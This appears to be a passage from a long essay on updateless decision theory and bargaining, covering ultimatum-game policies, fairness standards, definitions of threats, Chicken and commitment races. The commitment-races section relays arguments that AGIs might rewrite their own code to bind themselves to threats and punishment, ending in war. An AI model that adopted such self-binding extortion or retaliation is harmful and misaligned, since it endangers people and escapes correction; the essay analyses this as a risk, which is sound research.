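Small disagreements cost the two players very little. A responder who thinks she should get $5.00 accepts $4.99 about 99.8% of the time, so together they lose 2 cents on average, whereas a flat refusal would cost them the whole $10. This is the best argument for the probabilistic version, because two people who try to be fair will rarely arrive at exactly the same number, particularly when they are dividing something more complicated than cash.

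### Can the two sides waste less?

The proposer can reduce the loss if he follows the same kind of policy. He believes the responder's fair share is $4, so he doesn't want her to profit from claiming more, but she currently expects only $3.33. He can therefore offer her $5 up to 40% of the time and $4 the rest of the time. At 40%, she expects $4 and he still expects $5, so their joint loss falls from $1.67 to $1.

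In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that each side name a fair division and receive the share the other side assigned to it. The agents who considered (12, 12) and (11, 13) fair would then get (11, 12), which is better for both than Yudkowsky's (10, 11).

Armstrong's version has no penalty for a greedy claim. Someone who names a division that gives him $9 only reduces what the other side gets, because the other side's division determines his own payment. If he is indifferent to the other side's loss, he might as well do it. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents who first maximise their own take and then, among equally good options, choose the worst one for everybody else. A pirate would claim as much as possible under Armstrong's version, but even a tiny penalty would stop him, since he cares about his own take first.

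Yudkowsky gave another reason for the penalty. Suppose a few people are soft enough to grant a claim to $9. If people lose nothing by claiming $9 from everyone else, then everyone has a reason to claim it, in case they meet one of the soft ones. When two people who both claim $9 meet, each allows the other only $1, and $8 is wasted. The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from occasionally meeting a soft partner.

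The commenters found that if both agents can reliably read each other's decision-making, they can keep shrinking their penalties, and the outcome approaches Armstrong's. It never reaches the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. According to Arbital, Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining method can both reach that boundary and give the other side no reason to lie about its preferences. Yudkowsky wanted to stay as close to the boundary as possible while keeping the incentives right. If Armstrong's proof also applies to claims about fairness, as Yudkowsky evidently thought, better design can reduce the loss from refusing but can't eliminate it.

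*Cooperative Oracles*, a post from June 2017, formalizes the 2013 rule for any number of players. Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which she doesn't consider herself exploited. It can include outcomes in which she exploits others. From the outcomes that are in everyone's fair set, the players choose one where switching to another of these outcomes couldn't make any player better off without making someone else worse off.

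The post uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that the fair sets overlap, so such an outcome exists. The main condition is that, whatever the others do, each player has some response that leaves her feeling unexploited, and that these responses vary continuously, in a technical sense, with the others' behaviour.

In one of the post's examples, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each believe that they should get 1.1 units of utility and that the other should get 0.8. Each will settle for less than 1.1, but for every unit that she falls short, she wants the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. If they both end up with *u*, then

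*u* = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − *u*)

and *u* comes to about 0.77. So each of them gets less than the 0.8 that the other was prepared to allow from the start. The theorem guarantees that they can meet, but they may have to meet at a rather poor outcome if both begin with inflated claims.

### Where the fair point comes from

All of this assumes that the responder has a fair point, the division she uses to judge offers. In his 2013 post, Yudkowsky openly assumes a "magical" solution that supplies it. An even split is the obvious answer when two strangers divide $10, but utilities have no natural common scale. Doubling all of one agent's utilities wouldn't change her choices, so the equality in (12, 12) doesn't by itself make the outcome fair.

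John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. Rescaling either side's utilities doesn't affect the choice. If both players value each dollar equally, the product *x* × (10 − *x*) is largest when each gets $5. But if the responder is poor and her first few dollars matter most to her, so that her utility is the square root of what she gets, the product is largest when she gets $3.33. Nash's solution gives the needier player less because she is more anxious not to lose the deal, which some people would call realistic but few would call fair.

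The Shapley value pays each player her average contribution to the total across all the orders in which the group could have assembled. In the ultimatum game, the first player to arrive adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each gets $5. Arbital applies the idea to a used car that is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer. A sale creates $3,000 of value, which the Shapley price of $6,500 splits evenly. A buyer who refuses to go above $5,300 is offering the seller a tenth of the gain, the same share as a proposer who offers $1 in the ultimatum game.

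A fair split is harder to choose if one side can harm the other. Suppose the proposer has a button that would cost the responder $6 and himself nothing. The CoCo value, a standard for games in which players can pay each other, gives each side half of the total, plus or minus half of the advantage that one side could secure if both cared only about beating the other. With the button, he gets $8 and she gets $2. According to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the Nash, CoCo and Shapley solutions are all special cases of one another, but a responder who took her fair point from the CoCo value would accept $3 less than an even split only because the proposer has the button.

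The next post in that series, from September 2022, proposed the ROSE value to deal with this. Adding buttons of any strength leaves the ROSE payoffs unchanged, so nobody gains by acquiring one. Its inventor proved that it was the only threat-resistant answer in a simple case where one side acts and the other can only pay, but could not prove this in general. The post ends with thought experiments in which certain conditional threats still work.

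Another approach tries to derive fairness from updatelessness itself. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* has the reader choose a policy without knowing whether she will be the proposer or the responder, and assume that her opponent has chosen the same one. With $100 at stake, someone who would offer a cent and refuse anything below $99.99 gets nothing in either role, while someone who would offer $50 and insist on $50 always gets $50. This rules out being greedy in both roles, but it doesn't rule out uneven splits. Someone who would offer $30 and accept $30 also gets $50 on average, $70 as proposer and $30 as responder. Preferring the even split takes some further reason, such as a dislike of risk or a shared expectation that everyone will settle on $50.

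That last consideration is a strong one, because more partners will accept fair demands than greedy ones. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, a post from August 2023, agrees that this makes greedy demands riskier. But it argues that each side still has a reason to fix its demand before learning the other's, since waiting gives up the chance to influence the bargain. On this view, Yudkowsky's proposal isn't enough to remove that incentive. Someone who locks in an offer of $1 gains nothing from a responder with the probabilistic policy, but he may gain if enough other people would take the dollar.

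### When the other side's gain is unknown

To work out her probability of accepting, the responder has to know how much the proposer would keep. She knows this in the laboratory, but the car's seller usually doesn't.

Suppose the car is worth $5,000 to her and either $8,000 or $6,000 to the buyer, and she considers an even split of the gain fair. The fair price is then $6,500 if the car is worth $8,000 to the buyer and $5,500 if it is worth $6,000. A buyer offers $5,500 and tells her that the car is worth only $6,000 to him. If he is lying and she accepts, he gains $2,500 instead of the $1,500 he would gain at the fair price. To make the lie unprofitable, she can accept such offers at most 60% of the time, but then she also turns away at least 40% of the buyers who told the truth.

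Whether this is worth doing depends on how many buyers would lie. If she accepts every offer of $5,500, everyone claims the car is worth $6,000 to them and she gains $500 each time. If she accepts 60% of them, buyers who value the car at $8,000 pay the fair $6,500, but she comes out ahead only if they make up more than one in six buyers. Below that proportion, the policy with the highest expected value lets some people exploit her. UDT would recommend that policy, so it sometimes conflicts with a rule against ever being exploited.

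Defenders of the probabilistic policy advise someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to simply refuse. The arithmetic gives this some support, because the safe probability of accepting shrinks towards zero as the other side's possible gain grows. But a person who followed the advice would give up everything the offer was worth to her in the cases where she had the least idea whether anyone was trying to exploit her.

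The responder also has to know what the proposer can get elsewhere. Yudkowsky warned about this in his 2013 post, using the example of an agent who sells paperclips. If a customer offers an unfair price, the agent might sell her only half as many as she wants, so that she loses out by being unfair. That fails if she can buy the other half next door on the same terms. Similarly, a proposer who can offer $1 to one responder after another will eventually find someone who accepts and keep $9, even if each of them refuses nearly half the time.

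### A second offer after a refusal

A proposer doesn't need a whole street if he can try again with the same person. He opens by offering $1, which the responder accepts about five times in nine. If she refuses, he apologises and offers $5, which she accepts because it is fair. He expects

9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9 = $7.22

and she expects $2.78. In terms of the earlier formula, a refusal no longer leaves him with nothing. It leaves him with the fair $5, so *D* equals *F*, and the highest safe probability of accepting his opening offer drops to zero.

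If she would always accept a fair offer later, she must therefore refuse every unfair opening offer. She can accept some unfair openings only if she treats her refusals as final at least some of the time. For example, if she would accept a later offer of $5 only half the time, she can safely accept an opening offer of $1 about 38% of the time.

The responder could turn down every unfair offer until the proposer's last one, and only then leave her answer to chance. The early refusals lose her nothing as long as a fair offer follows. But she has to recognise the final offer, and he has every reason to call his first offer final. People also improve their offers for honest reasons. A buyer might look at another car and find it worse than he had hoped, or learn something new about hers. She loses a good sale if she won't reopen the negotiation, but being willing to reopen it encourages low openings.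 Nobody in these discussions seems to have found a policy that avoids both problems.

Orthodox game theory treats repeated offers differently. In Game Theory 101's *The Power of Counteroffers*, the responder can reject an offer and make her own after a delay that reduces the money. If the delay cuts the money from $10 to $5, she could refuse and claim nearly all of the $5, so the proposer has to offer her about $5 at the start. The even split results from the cost of waiting, without appeal to fairness. If the delay removed only a tenth of the money, the same reasoning would give her about $9.

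### Rolling the die

The responder's policy also works only if the proposer can't foresee the random event. If he knows in advance how the die will fall, he offers $1 when she will accept it and $5 when she won't. This brings him $7.22 on average, the same as the second offer did. A person who tries to choose at random in her head is probably too predictable to a superintelligence that knows her well. She would do better to roll a physical die after the offer arrives, but that helps only if nobody can predict or influence the roll.

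A person who lets chance decide whether she accepts an offer has to abide by the result. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer, who led a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, did this at an annual performance review. He published in advance the probability that he would stay in his job after each possible outcome: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if his boss put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed.

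The writer's boss never saw the roll. The writer had offered to generate the number in a way that could be checked, but the company didn't think it necessary. So he could have rolled badly, decided to keep his job anyway, and said nothing. If his boss had suspected this, the schedule would have had no effect. One reader warned that in a workplace less used to quantitative risk, such a schedule would earn him a reputation for playing nasty games.

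A responder who rolls a refusal is in much the same position as the refuser who gets a blackmail letter by mistake. She has been offered $4 and must turn it down for the sake of a policy. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, she should take the money. The sums are smaller here, and she has to make the sacrifice only one time in six. But if she rolls again whenever she dislikes the result, she is in effect accepting every offer.

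### Is refusing itself a threat?

A responder who will refuse an offer of $1 four times in nine is making a threat, by the same definition that fitted the ex-employee's letter. Each refusal costs her $1 and the proposer $9, and she refuses only so that he will offer more. Readers of LessWrong raised this objection again in July 2026. It is awkward for the logical decision theories because their supporters often say that their agents ignore threats, and a proposer who ignored this one would offer $1.

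Some people reply by defining a threat more narrowly, saying that someone makes one only if they would do the harmful thing *because* the other person dislikes it. Blackmailers release secrets for that reason, but the responder also turns down $1 for that reason, so this definition doesn't help her.

A more promising test is to compare how each person fares with how they would have fared if the two had never met. A blackmailer who publishes leaves his target worse off than if they had never met. A responder who refuses leaves the proposer with nothing, which is what he would have had without her. This test distinguishes refusal from blackmail, but it doesn't distinguish a responder who insists on $5 from one who insists on $9, since both are only withholding their cooperation.

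We also can't easily give up the power to withhold, because a standard that discounts every threat to walk away leaves very little to people whose only bargaining power is that they can walk away. One reader of the ROSE proposal pointed out that it gives a baker only one cent for a loaf he has already baked and will have to throw away if his customer doesn't buy it. Throwing it away would hurt her and gain him nothing, so the ROSE value gives that threat no weight. Even if he phones her before he bakes, while he can still save the $1 that the ingredients cost, he gets only $1.01.

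In *planecrash*, Yudkowsky presents the policy as a way to keep either side from gaining by distorting its own estimate of what is fair, rather than as retaliation. That description is reasonable when both players believe an even split is fair, because the proposer would have offered $5 anyway and the responder's willingness to refuse takes nothing from him. But a proposer who honestly believes he is owed $6 sees her as willing to destroy $10 to extract an extra dollar from him, and by the same rule he should give way to her only some of the time.

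## A boulder, a rock marked "$9" and a mortgage: what counts as a threat

Someone who has decided never to give in to threats still has to recognise them. If her definition of a threat is too narrow, people can exploit her by disguising their demands, and if it is too broad, she will end up refusing to pay her mortgage or to move out of the way of a boulder.

Mikhail Samin, who promotes the probabilistic policy on LessWrong as a general answer to threats, advises the person being threatened to ignore what goes on inside the other player. If the other player is a stone with "Threat" written on it, she should respond as she would to anyone else making that demand, even though a stone seems unable to respond to her, because then fewer people will throw such stones at her. If she knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, he says she should refuse.

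In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Dai put the two pieces of advice together and asked about a boulder rolling towards a driver's car and a charging animal too dumb to model her thoughts. She should obviously get out of the way in both cases. But she sees only a stone in the first case, so she presumably doesn't know its payoffs, and under the combined advice she presumably shouldn't swerve.

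### Does yielding bring more of the same?

Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs, and that a UDT or FDT agent would swerve. A driver who follows either theory considers how many boulders would come at her under each policy. Suppose that swerving costs her $500 in scraped paint and a collision would cost $50,000. By the same reasoning as for blackmail letters, holding her course is the better policy only if swerving would bring more than 100 times as many boulders. But both policies bring the same number, because a landslide doesn't depend on what drivers do.

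The same usually goes for a charging bull. But a person's policy can matter even if the animal doesn't understand decision theory. A dog that gets a sausage whenever it growls will growl more often, which gives its owner a reason to refuse that a passing stranger doesn't have.

Christopher King gives a harder case in *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets what they named. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose an LDT agent plays against a rock with "$9" painted on it. The agent gets $1 by naming $1 and nothing by naming more, so it names $1, leaving $9 for the rock. Because the game is symmetrical, two LDT agents can average at most $5 each, so the rock does better against an LDT agent than a second LDT agent would.

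This doesn't mean anyone should try to become a rock. If a player builds a robot that always names $9, the LDT agent will refuse its demand, because giving in would lead players to send her more robots. King accepts that only a natural rock can win, and a rock can't use the money. If someone sent the rock, the agent can treat it as his offer of $1 and accept just under five times in nine, so that he gains nothing by sending it.

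King's argument applies to any agent, not only to one that follows LDT. If an agent always names $1 against the rock, then the rock gets $9 from playing that agent, while the agent gets at most $5 from playing a copy of itself. If the agent sometimes names more than $1 against the rock, then it averages less than $1 there, and a rock marked "$1" outperforms it. So no agent does best in every problem. Defenders of LDT answer that the first problem isn't fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because the opponent reacts to how a player came to name $9 as well as to the number. King replies that anyone who follows a decision theory should expect to meet others who follow it. He has a point, but his proof gives nobody a better policy to switch to, because the opponent would treat someone who chose to become a rock the same way it treats the robot.

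One reader described customer service staff who keep their jobs by turning away customers with complaints and never passing a call to a superior. Arguing with such an employee is about as useful as arguing with a boulder, because he has no authority to offer better terms. But his employer gave him those instructions because customers tend to give up, so yielding encourages more refusals. LDT therefore recommends treating his refusal as the company's own. However, the company writes one script for everybody, and a single customer's persistence won't change it unless the company keeps notes on her or many other customers decide as she does.

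### Why the other side would do it

In these cases the target asks what her own policy brings about. The discussion under Samin's post also produced a test based on the other party's incentives, by which an act is a threat if that party would find it worth doing only to change the target's behaviour.

One reader proposed this as a caveat, warning that people who try to live by LDT will have a bad time if they ignore "threats" such as "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Suppose a borrower stops paying, and the bank can sell her house for $180,000 after costs. It would sell even if no other borrower ever heard about it, because otherwise it gets nothing. By the test, the bank is only telling her what it will do. Samin says an LDT agent pays rent for the same reason, because the landlord would evict her to let the flat to someone else, not merely to frighten her into paying.

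The test also has to cover how a person came to have his incentives. Once the ex-employee with the customer files had made his $20,000 deposit, publishing them was in his interest. If we looked only at his incentives on the day, the deposit would have turned his threat into a statement of fact. But he arranged those incentives to make the owner pay, so his letter is still a threat.

But the bank's letter to a mortgage borrower can become a threat under this test if house prices collapse. Suppose the bank can repossess the house and clear $120,000, or accept lower payments worth $150,000. Repossession would then cost it $30,000, and it would go ahead only to discourage borrowers from asking for relief.

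That doesn't mean an LDT borrower should defy it. The bank lent her the money because it expected her to repay, much as the driver in the desert gave his passenger a lift because he expected her to pay. If the bank had foreseen that she would stop paying whenever repossession became unprofitable, it might not have lent to her. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on a site about s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale), points out that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, while keeping a bargain encourages them to trade with you. The borrower may be glad that a policy of repaying brings her more offers like this one.

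### Taxes and prison

Governments imprison tax evaders at some expense, largely so that people will pay, so taxation seems to count as a threat under the test. One participant in the discussion called taxes "somewhat threat-shaped" but doubted that they were unfair, since people want everyone to pay so that good government can work, and anyone who disagrees can move abroad. Another pointed out that moving doesn't free Americans, who owe US tax wherever they live. A third thought a citizen would gain nothing by withholding her taxes with some calculated probability, because nearly everyone else pays and the government can easily overpower one person who doesn't.

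They also disagreed about criminal punishment. Locking up a burglar to stop him from burgling is worth doing for its own sake, so it passes the test, but locking him up only as an example to others fails it. One participant concluded that this kind of deterrence wouldn't work on smarter people. Another objected that the state still has good reason to carry out its punishments because of the impression they make on everyone else. If preventing crime is in people's interest, he argued, a more intelligent population should be able to make punishment work at least as well as ours does. The reply was that intelligent people would overthrow a government that made unfair threats, which changes the subject from whether punishment is a threat to whether it is fair.

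*Factors of extortion scenarios* separates those two questions. Some countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would walk past by default, so the law is technically extortion. People support it because it makes the average person better off. This explains why most of us accept punishment but condemn blackmail, although both can meet the definition of a threat. The explanation is less useful to a particular target, for whom the arrangement may be a bad deal.

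The essay defines extortion by comparison with a "default option", perhaps what someone would do if they were simply maximising their own utility, though it describes this notion as vague. A reader who had questioned Yudkowsky about this reported his example of a buyer who stands to gain $1 million from a work of art and values his life at $1 billion. A 10% chance that the seller will refuse to trade costs him $100,000 on average, and so does a 0.01% chance that the seller will shoot him. Yudkowsky held that decision theory treats the two differently despite their equal impact. Most people would agree about the shooting. But a seller who was simply maximising her own utility would have made the trade, so refusing also departs from this default, and the default doesn't explain the difference.

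Voting raises the same difficulty. *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* considers voters who would get twice as much from Kamala Harris as from Donald Trump. They therefore vote for her with probability two-thirds, and adjust that probability as the candidates grant their demands. Voting for Trump the rest of the time makes sense only as pressure on Harris, so it is a threat by the test. Staying at home is also a threat if they would otherwise have voted for her, although many people would see that as merely withholding support.

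### Boulders made to order

If LDT agents swerve for boulders, then, as Dai pointed out, other agents gain by making themselves look like boulders. They might also gain by never using LDT or modelling anyone else in detail, since an LDT agent's policy can deter only agents that are able to take it into account.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"* shows how this temptation arises between two bargaining programs. Bob considers writing one that lowers its demands whenever they clash with those of Alice's program. But that gives Alice an incentive to make hers demand more from any program of that kind. If Bob is willing to risk having no deal, he may have a strategic reason to prefer a program that, like a boulder, never checks whether the demands clash.

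An extorter can also disguise what he wants. Suppose bandits tell some farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. If the bandits would happily kill them and take everything, by the test this is not a threat, and the farmers should hand over the wheat. So bandits who would lose too much in a fight have good reason to pretend they are willing to have one. One reader noted that the farmers must now judge whether the bandits are bluffing, which is much more complicated than "don't give in to threats".

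Samin's reply is that LDT agents yield to natural boulders but not to boulders that someone made in order to exploit yielding. Someone who turns himself into a boulder because he expects some agents somewhere to swerve is making a threat, even if he didn't have LDT agents in mind. Refusing to yield removes the incentive to make such boulders if the target can tell where a boulder came from, but the two kinds may look identical to the driver.

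When she can't tell whether a boulder was sent deliberately or fell naturally, she has to choose one policy for both. Assume people would stop sending boulders if they knew she wouldn't swerve. Swerving costs her $500 for every boulder, while never swerving costs her $50,000 for every natural one. She should hold her course only if more than 99% of the boulders that come at drivers who swerve are deliberate, so people can send up to 99 boulders for every natural one before she would do better to stop swerving.

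She can be much more suspicious of rocks marked "$9", because refusing a natural one costs her only $1. As with the proposers who offer $1 to everyone, if more than one rock in ten is deliberate, she does better by yielding just under five times in nine than by always yielding.

She may improve her odds by investigating or by finding an alternative to yielding. Samin suggested that if people can turn themselves into animals, she could sometimes use a tranquilliser gun on whatever is charging at her. Another participant accepted that a smarter agent could probably deceive her about what she was facing, but saw this as a problem for any decision theory. That is true, but the deception is a bigger problem for a theory that recommends different responses to two boulders that look identical.

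### When extortion pays

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three rough conditions under which extortion works well:

1. The extorter stands to gain much more than he could lose.
2. The target saves little by refusing successfully, compared with the extra harm she suffers if he carries out the threat.
3. The threat harms her much more than it harms him.

In the essay's example, Alice and Bob start with $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob could also have a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in response, pressing her button in effect costs her $2,500 and him $11,000 (more than he has, but the comparison still works). The table applies the three conditions to this example and to the earlier blackmail cases.

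| Case | Extorter's possible gain ÷ loss | Target's possible saving ÷ extra harm | Harm to target ÷ harm to extorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Alice's button, if Bob retaliates | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| The customer files | 2 | 0.05 | 40 |
| Mechanical blackmail | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |

An extorter wants the first and third numbers to be high and the second to be low. The ex-employee is in a stronger position than Alice, while the two blackmailers who would suffer as much as their targets are in weak ones. The threats most likely to work are also the hardest to tell from facts. If Alice's button cost her only $50, her first number would rise to 20 and her third to 200. If pressing it made her a profit, it would no longer count as a threat under the test, and Bob would have to treat it as he treats a mortgage.

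Bob's button is a threat by the same test, since pressing it would cost him $1,000 and bring him no direct benefit. If Alice ignored all threats, she would ignore his too. The essay calls his response retaliation because it follows someone else's harmful act, but warns that preparing to retaliate can look just like preparing to extort.

The number of targets also matters. Suppose Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people. If they don't help one another, she can threaten them separately without fear of punishment. If they always retaliate together, she has less to gain from each and just as much to lose. If she threatens all ten at once, each may hold out in the hope that the others will pay. The essay tentatively suggests that splitting up in this way might protect a group.

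### No formal theory yet

Dai also asked Samin whether anyone could state LDT precisely enough to derive these verdicts mathematically. Another reader, Thomas Kwa, recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party about a year earlier that this was an open problem. Samin said he would be moderately surprised if UDT or FDT favoured a better policy than his. That is a reasonable guess, but he did not derive it. Dai no longer fully endorses UDT, though he still thinks it better than any other specific approach he knows.

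To determine whether a boulder is a threat, an agent would have to work out whether it would still be rolling towards her if her decision procedure gave a different answer. This is the problem of logical dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares left open, but it now also involves someone else's motives. Arbital describes bargaining between two LDT agents as "less straightforward" than the case of a CDT proposer who can predict an LDT responder, since each LDT agent could regard the other's firmness as a boulder deliberately rolled down the hill, and refuse to swerve.

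## Two drivers who both commit first: Chicken between updateless agents

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. Samin uses it to show how his policy works when refusing would be a disaster for both sides. In his version, each driver loses 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, the one who goes straight gets 5 and the other loses 1. If both swerve, both get 0.

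The drivers' combined payoff is highest if exactly one of them swerves. If they toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, each gets 2 on average, and Samin takes this as the fair value.

Suppose the other driver won't toss a coin. He throws his steering wheel out of the window where she can see it, so he can only go straight. If she swerves with probability *p*, he expects

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 105*p* − 100

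This is less than 2 as long as *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%, so she swerves slightly less often than that. This is the same rule a responder used to decide how often to accept an unfair offer.

This has a downside for her, and whether it is worth accepting depends on how many drivers foresee her policy and respond in whatever way is best for them, and how many throw out their steering wheels regardless. The last column of the table shows what share of drivers must adapt to her before each policy earns her more than always swerving.

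| When he has committed, she | He expects | She expects | Share of drivers who must adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| always swerves | 5 | −1 | |
| swerves 97.1% of the time | 2 | −3.83 | 48.5% |
| never swerves | −100 | −100 | 97.1% |

Samin points out that swerving 97% of the time is far better than never giving in. But she loses almost four times as much this way as she would by always yielding, and about half of all drivers must adapt to her before she gains from it. When she was dividing $10, only one proposer in ten had to adapt.

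The policy is also harder to carry out, because about three times in a hundred she has to drive straight at a car she knows can't turn. And it deters only a driver who can tell her apart from someone who always swerves.

But if the other driver adapts to her policy, she could get more than 2 by throwing out her own wheel first. Everyone who adapts would then swerve, and she would get 5 from each. This beats the probabilistic policy if more than about 97% of drivers adapt. The updateless reasoning that led her to resist his demand now leads her, if she is confident enough that he will adapt, to make the same demand of him, and he may be reasoning the same way about her.

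### Racing to commit

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in his 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem*. In a commitment race, each side tries to bind itself before it learns what the other has done. Kokotajlo is concerned with agents who choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone behaved badly to create their current options. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one who commits first can largely control what the other does.

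An agent can commit "first" without committing earlier in time. Each agent gradually learns about the other by thinking, and yields to whatever commitments it has discovered so far, so it can lose by working out too soon what its opponent will do. Becoming updateless is itself a move in the race to commit; Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once.

If both sides hurry to commit, they may do so without knowing about each other's commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AGIs), each of which thinks briefly about game theory and then rewrites itself to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into a war.

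The two standards can be close. For the poor responder whose utility is the square root of her money, Nash's solution gave $3.33 out of $10, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives $3.82. Two agents who had each committed to punishing any demand above their own standard would punish each other over a difference of 49 cents.

Kokotajlo argues that we can't count on an AGI to see this coming and choose a better commitment. In his view, both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has an individual incentive to commit while it still knows little. They may therefore be less wise when they commit than people thinking calmly about the problem today.

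Kokotajlo also considers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among humans. He answers that an AGI can bind itself far more firmly by changing its own code, and that others may find its threats easier to believe and harder to punish. He adds that people do fight when there is no authority over them. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

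Yudkowsky replied in the comments that commitment races happen only between agents who behave like idiots when someone appears to have committed. In the ultimatum game, he would answer an unfair demand with the probabilistic policy, however early the other side had committed to the demand. Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably cope with commitment races. He was less sure that the first AGIs would be rational in that sense, since an expert who was asked today for a theory of rationality would probably give CDT, EDT or standard game theory.

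Dai doubted that the problem was solved even in theory. He had been thinking about it on and off since 2009, and he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. He thought the solution might be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as they could. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't solve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

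Kokotajlo has since given a reason for hope. Racing to make harsh demands is a good strategy only if most other agents give in. Real agents, whether produced by evolution or by engineers, will probably start out with some defences against exploitation, so a bully would mostly end up in damaging fights. He expects AGIs to handle this problem better than humans do, but still treats it as one of his main priorities.

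*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also counts commitment races among the dangers of giving AI agents reliable ways to bind themselves. The report notes that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally makes an agent stronger, so each side has good reason to want this technology even though it endangers both.

### An argument that works for both sides

The case for refusing threats has so far depended on the other side adapting to the refusal. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni asks why anyone should be confident that it will. A target who refuses extortion doesn't adapt her policy to the extorter's, because that would let him exploit her. He can refuse to adapt to hers for the same reason.

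In mechanical blackmail, the target refuses because the blackmailer would foresee her refusal and leave her alone. But he could also adopt a policy of starting his program against everyone, whatever he foresees. A target who predicts this policy will pay, because refusing no longer prevents the letter. If targets should ignore threats in order to discourage them, the same reasoning implies that blackmailers should ignore refusals.

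The policy that looks best to each side then depends on its prior beliefs. Suppose that each blackmailer either predicts perfectly and spares refusers, or writes to everyone. With the payoffs of mechanical blackmail, refusing is the target's better policy only if she thinks that fewer than one blackmailer in 1,000 writes to everyone. A blackmailer who does so still needs to think that more than 99.9% of targets will pay. If both hold these beliefs, each loses $1,000,000, even though both have applied the theory correctly.

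Such extreme beliefs are probably rare, but much weaker ones are enough in the case of the customer files. An ex-employee who has bound himself to publish gains by writing to every company if more than a third of them will pay. The owner gains by refusing if fewer than 5% of extorters would write to a known refuser. He could reasonably estimate that 40% of companies will pay, while she estimates that 4% of extorters would write to a known refuser. He would then write, she would refuse, and he would publish.

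In Chicken, two updateless drivers who both decline to respond to each other's choice are back where they would be if they had to choose at the same moment. If a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability *q*, going straight is better for her when

5*q* − 100(1 − *q*) > −(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above 99/104, or about 95.2%. If both are more confident than that, they crash.

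A driver who minds the crash less needs less confidence to go straight. If she would lose only 10 in a crash, she should go straight when *q* is above 64%, and if she would lose 2, when *q* is above 17%. This is why DiGiovanni worries about AIs with unusual values. He expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but he thinks people put too much confidence in the usual arguments for this.

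Shared beliefs would remove most of the danger. If both drivers know the payoffs and expect the same of each other, the standard symmetrical solution is for each to go straight 4.8% of the time. They then crash about once in 430 meetings, and each loses about 0.05 on average. That loss is small, though still worse than the average result of tossing a coin to decide who swerves.

If two advanced agents each knew that the other ran the same decision procedure, each could reason that choosing the coin toss would make the other choose it too. But DiGiovanni argues that two agents can endorse the same decision theory without having the same procedure. They may describe the situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard. Experience may not make their procedures more alike either, because the best way to bargain depends on the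 opponent, and they may have met different opponents.

Conditional commitments work well in the prisoner's dilemma, but they don't resolve Chicken. A program can cooperate if the other program's code matches its own and defect otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) recounts that two such programs cooperate in equilibrium. This needs no exotic decision theory, since a CDT agent could submit the program. But players in the prisoner's dilemma already agree on which outcome they would like to reach together, whereas in Chicken each prefers the outcome in which the other swerves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes the question of which equilibrium players will reach as unsolved and arguably unsolvable.

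### What if he had foreseen it?

Long before UDT, the philosopher Allan Gibbard discussed the same trap in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), which compares two ways for a player to assess a strategy. The sensible way is to check whether the strategy is the best reply to what an opponent who expected it would do. The other is to compare how well each strategy would do if the opponent had foreseen it and responded. The second way amounts to reasoning as if one moved first, and Gibbard says it leads both drivers to go straight on to their deaths.

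He explains the mistake with a multiple-choice test. Someone has won two prizes, of $58 and $67, and can collect the money only by marking the correct total. She is good at arithmetic, so she can be confident that if she is going to mark $130, then $130 is correct. But she would be foolish to mark it for that reason, because the total is $125 whatever she marks. Likewise, a driver may be confident that her opponent will expect whatever she ends up doing, but it doesn't follow that if she *were* to go straight, he would have expected it and swerved.

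A defender of FDT can answer that a good predictor's forecast, unlike the sum, depends on her decision procedure. That reply seems fair when only one side is predicting, but it is much less convincing when both are, because each driver then needs the other to adapt.

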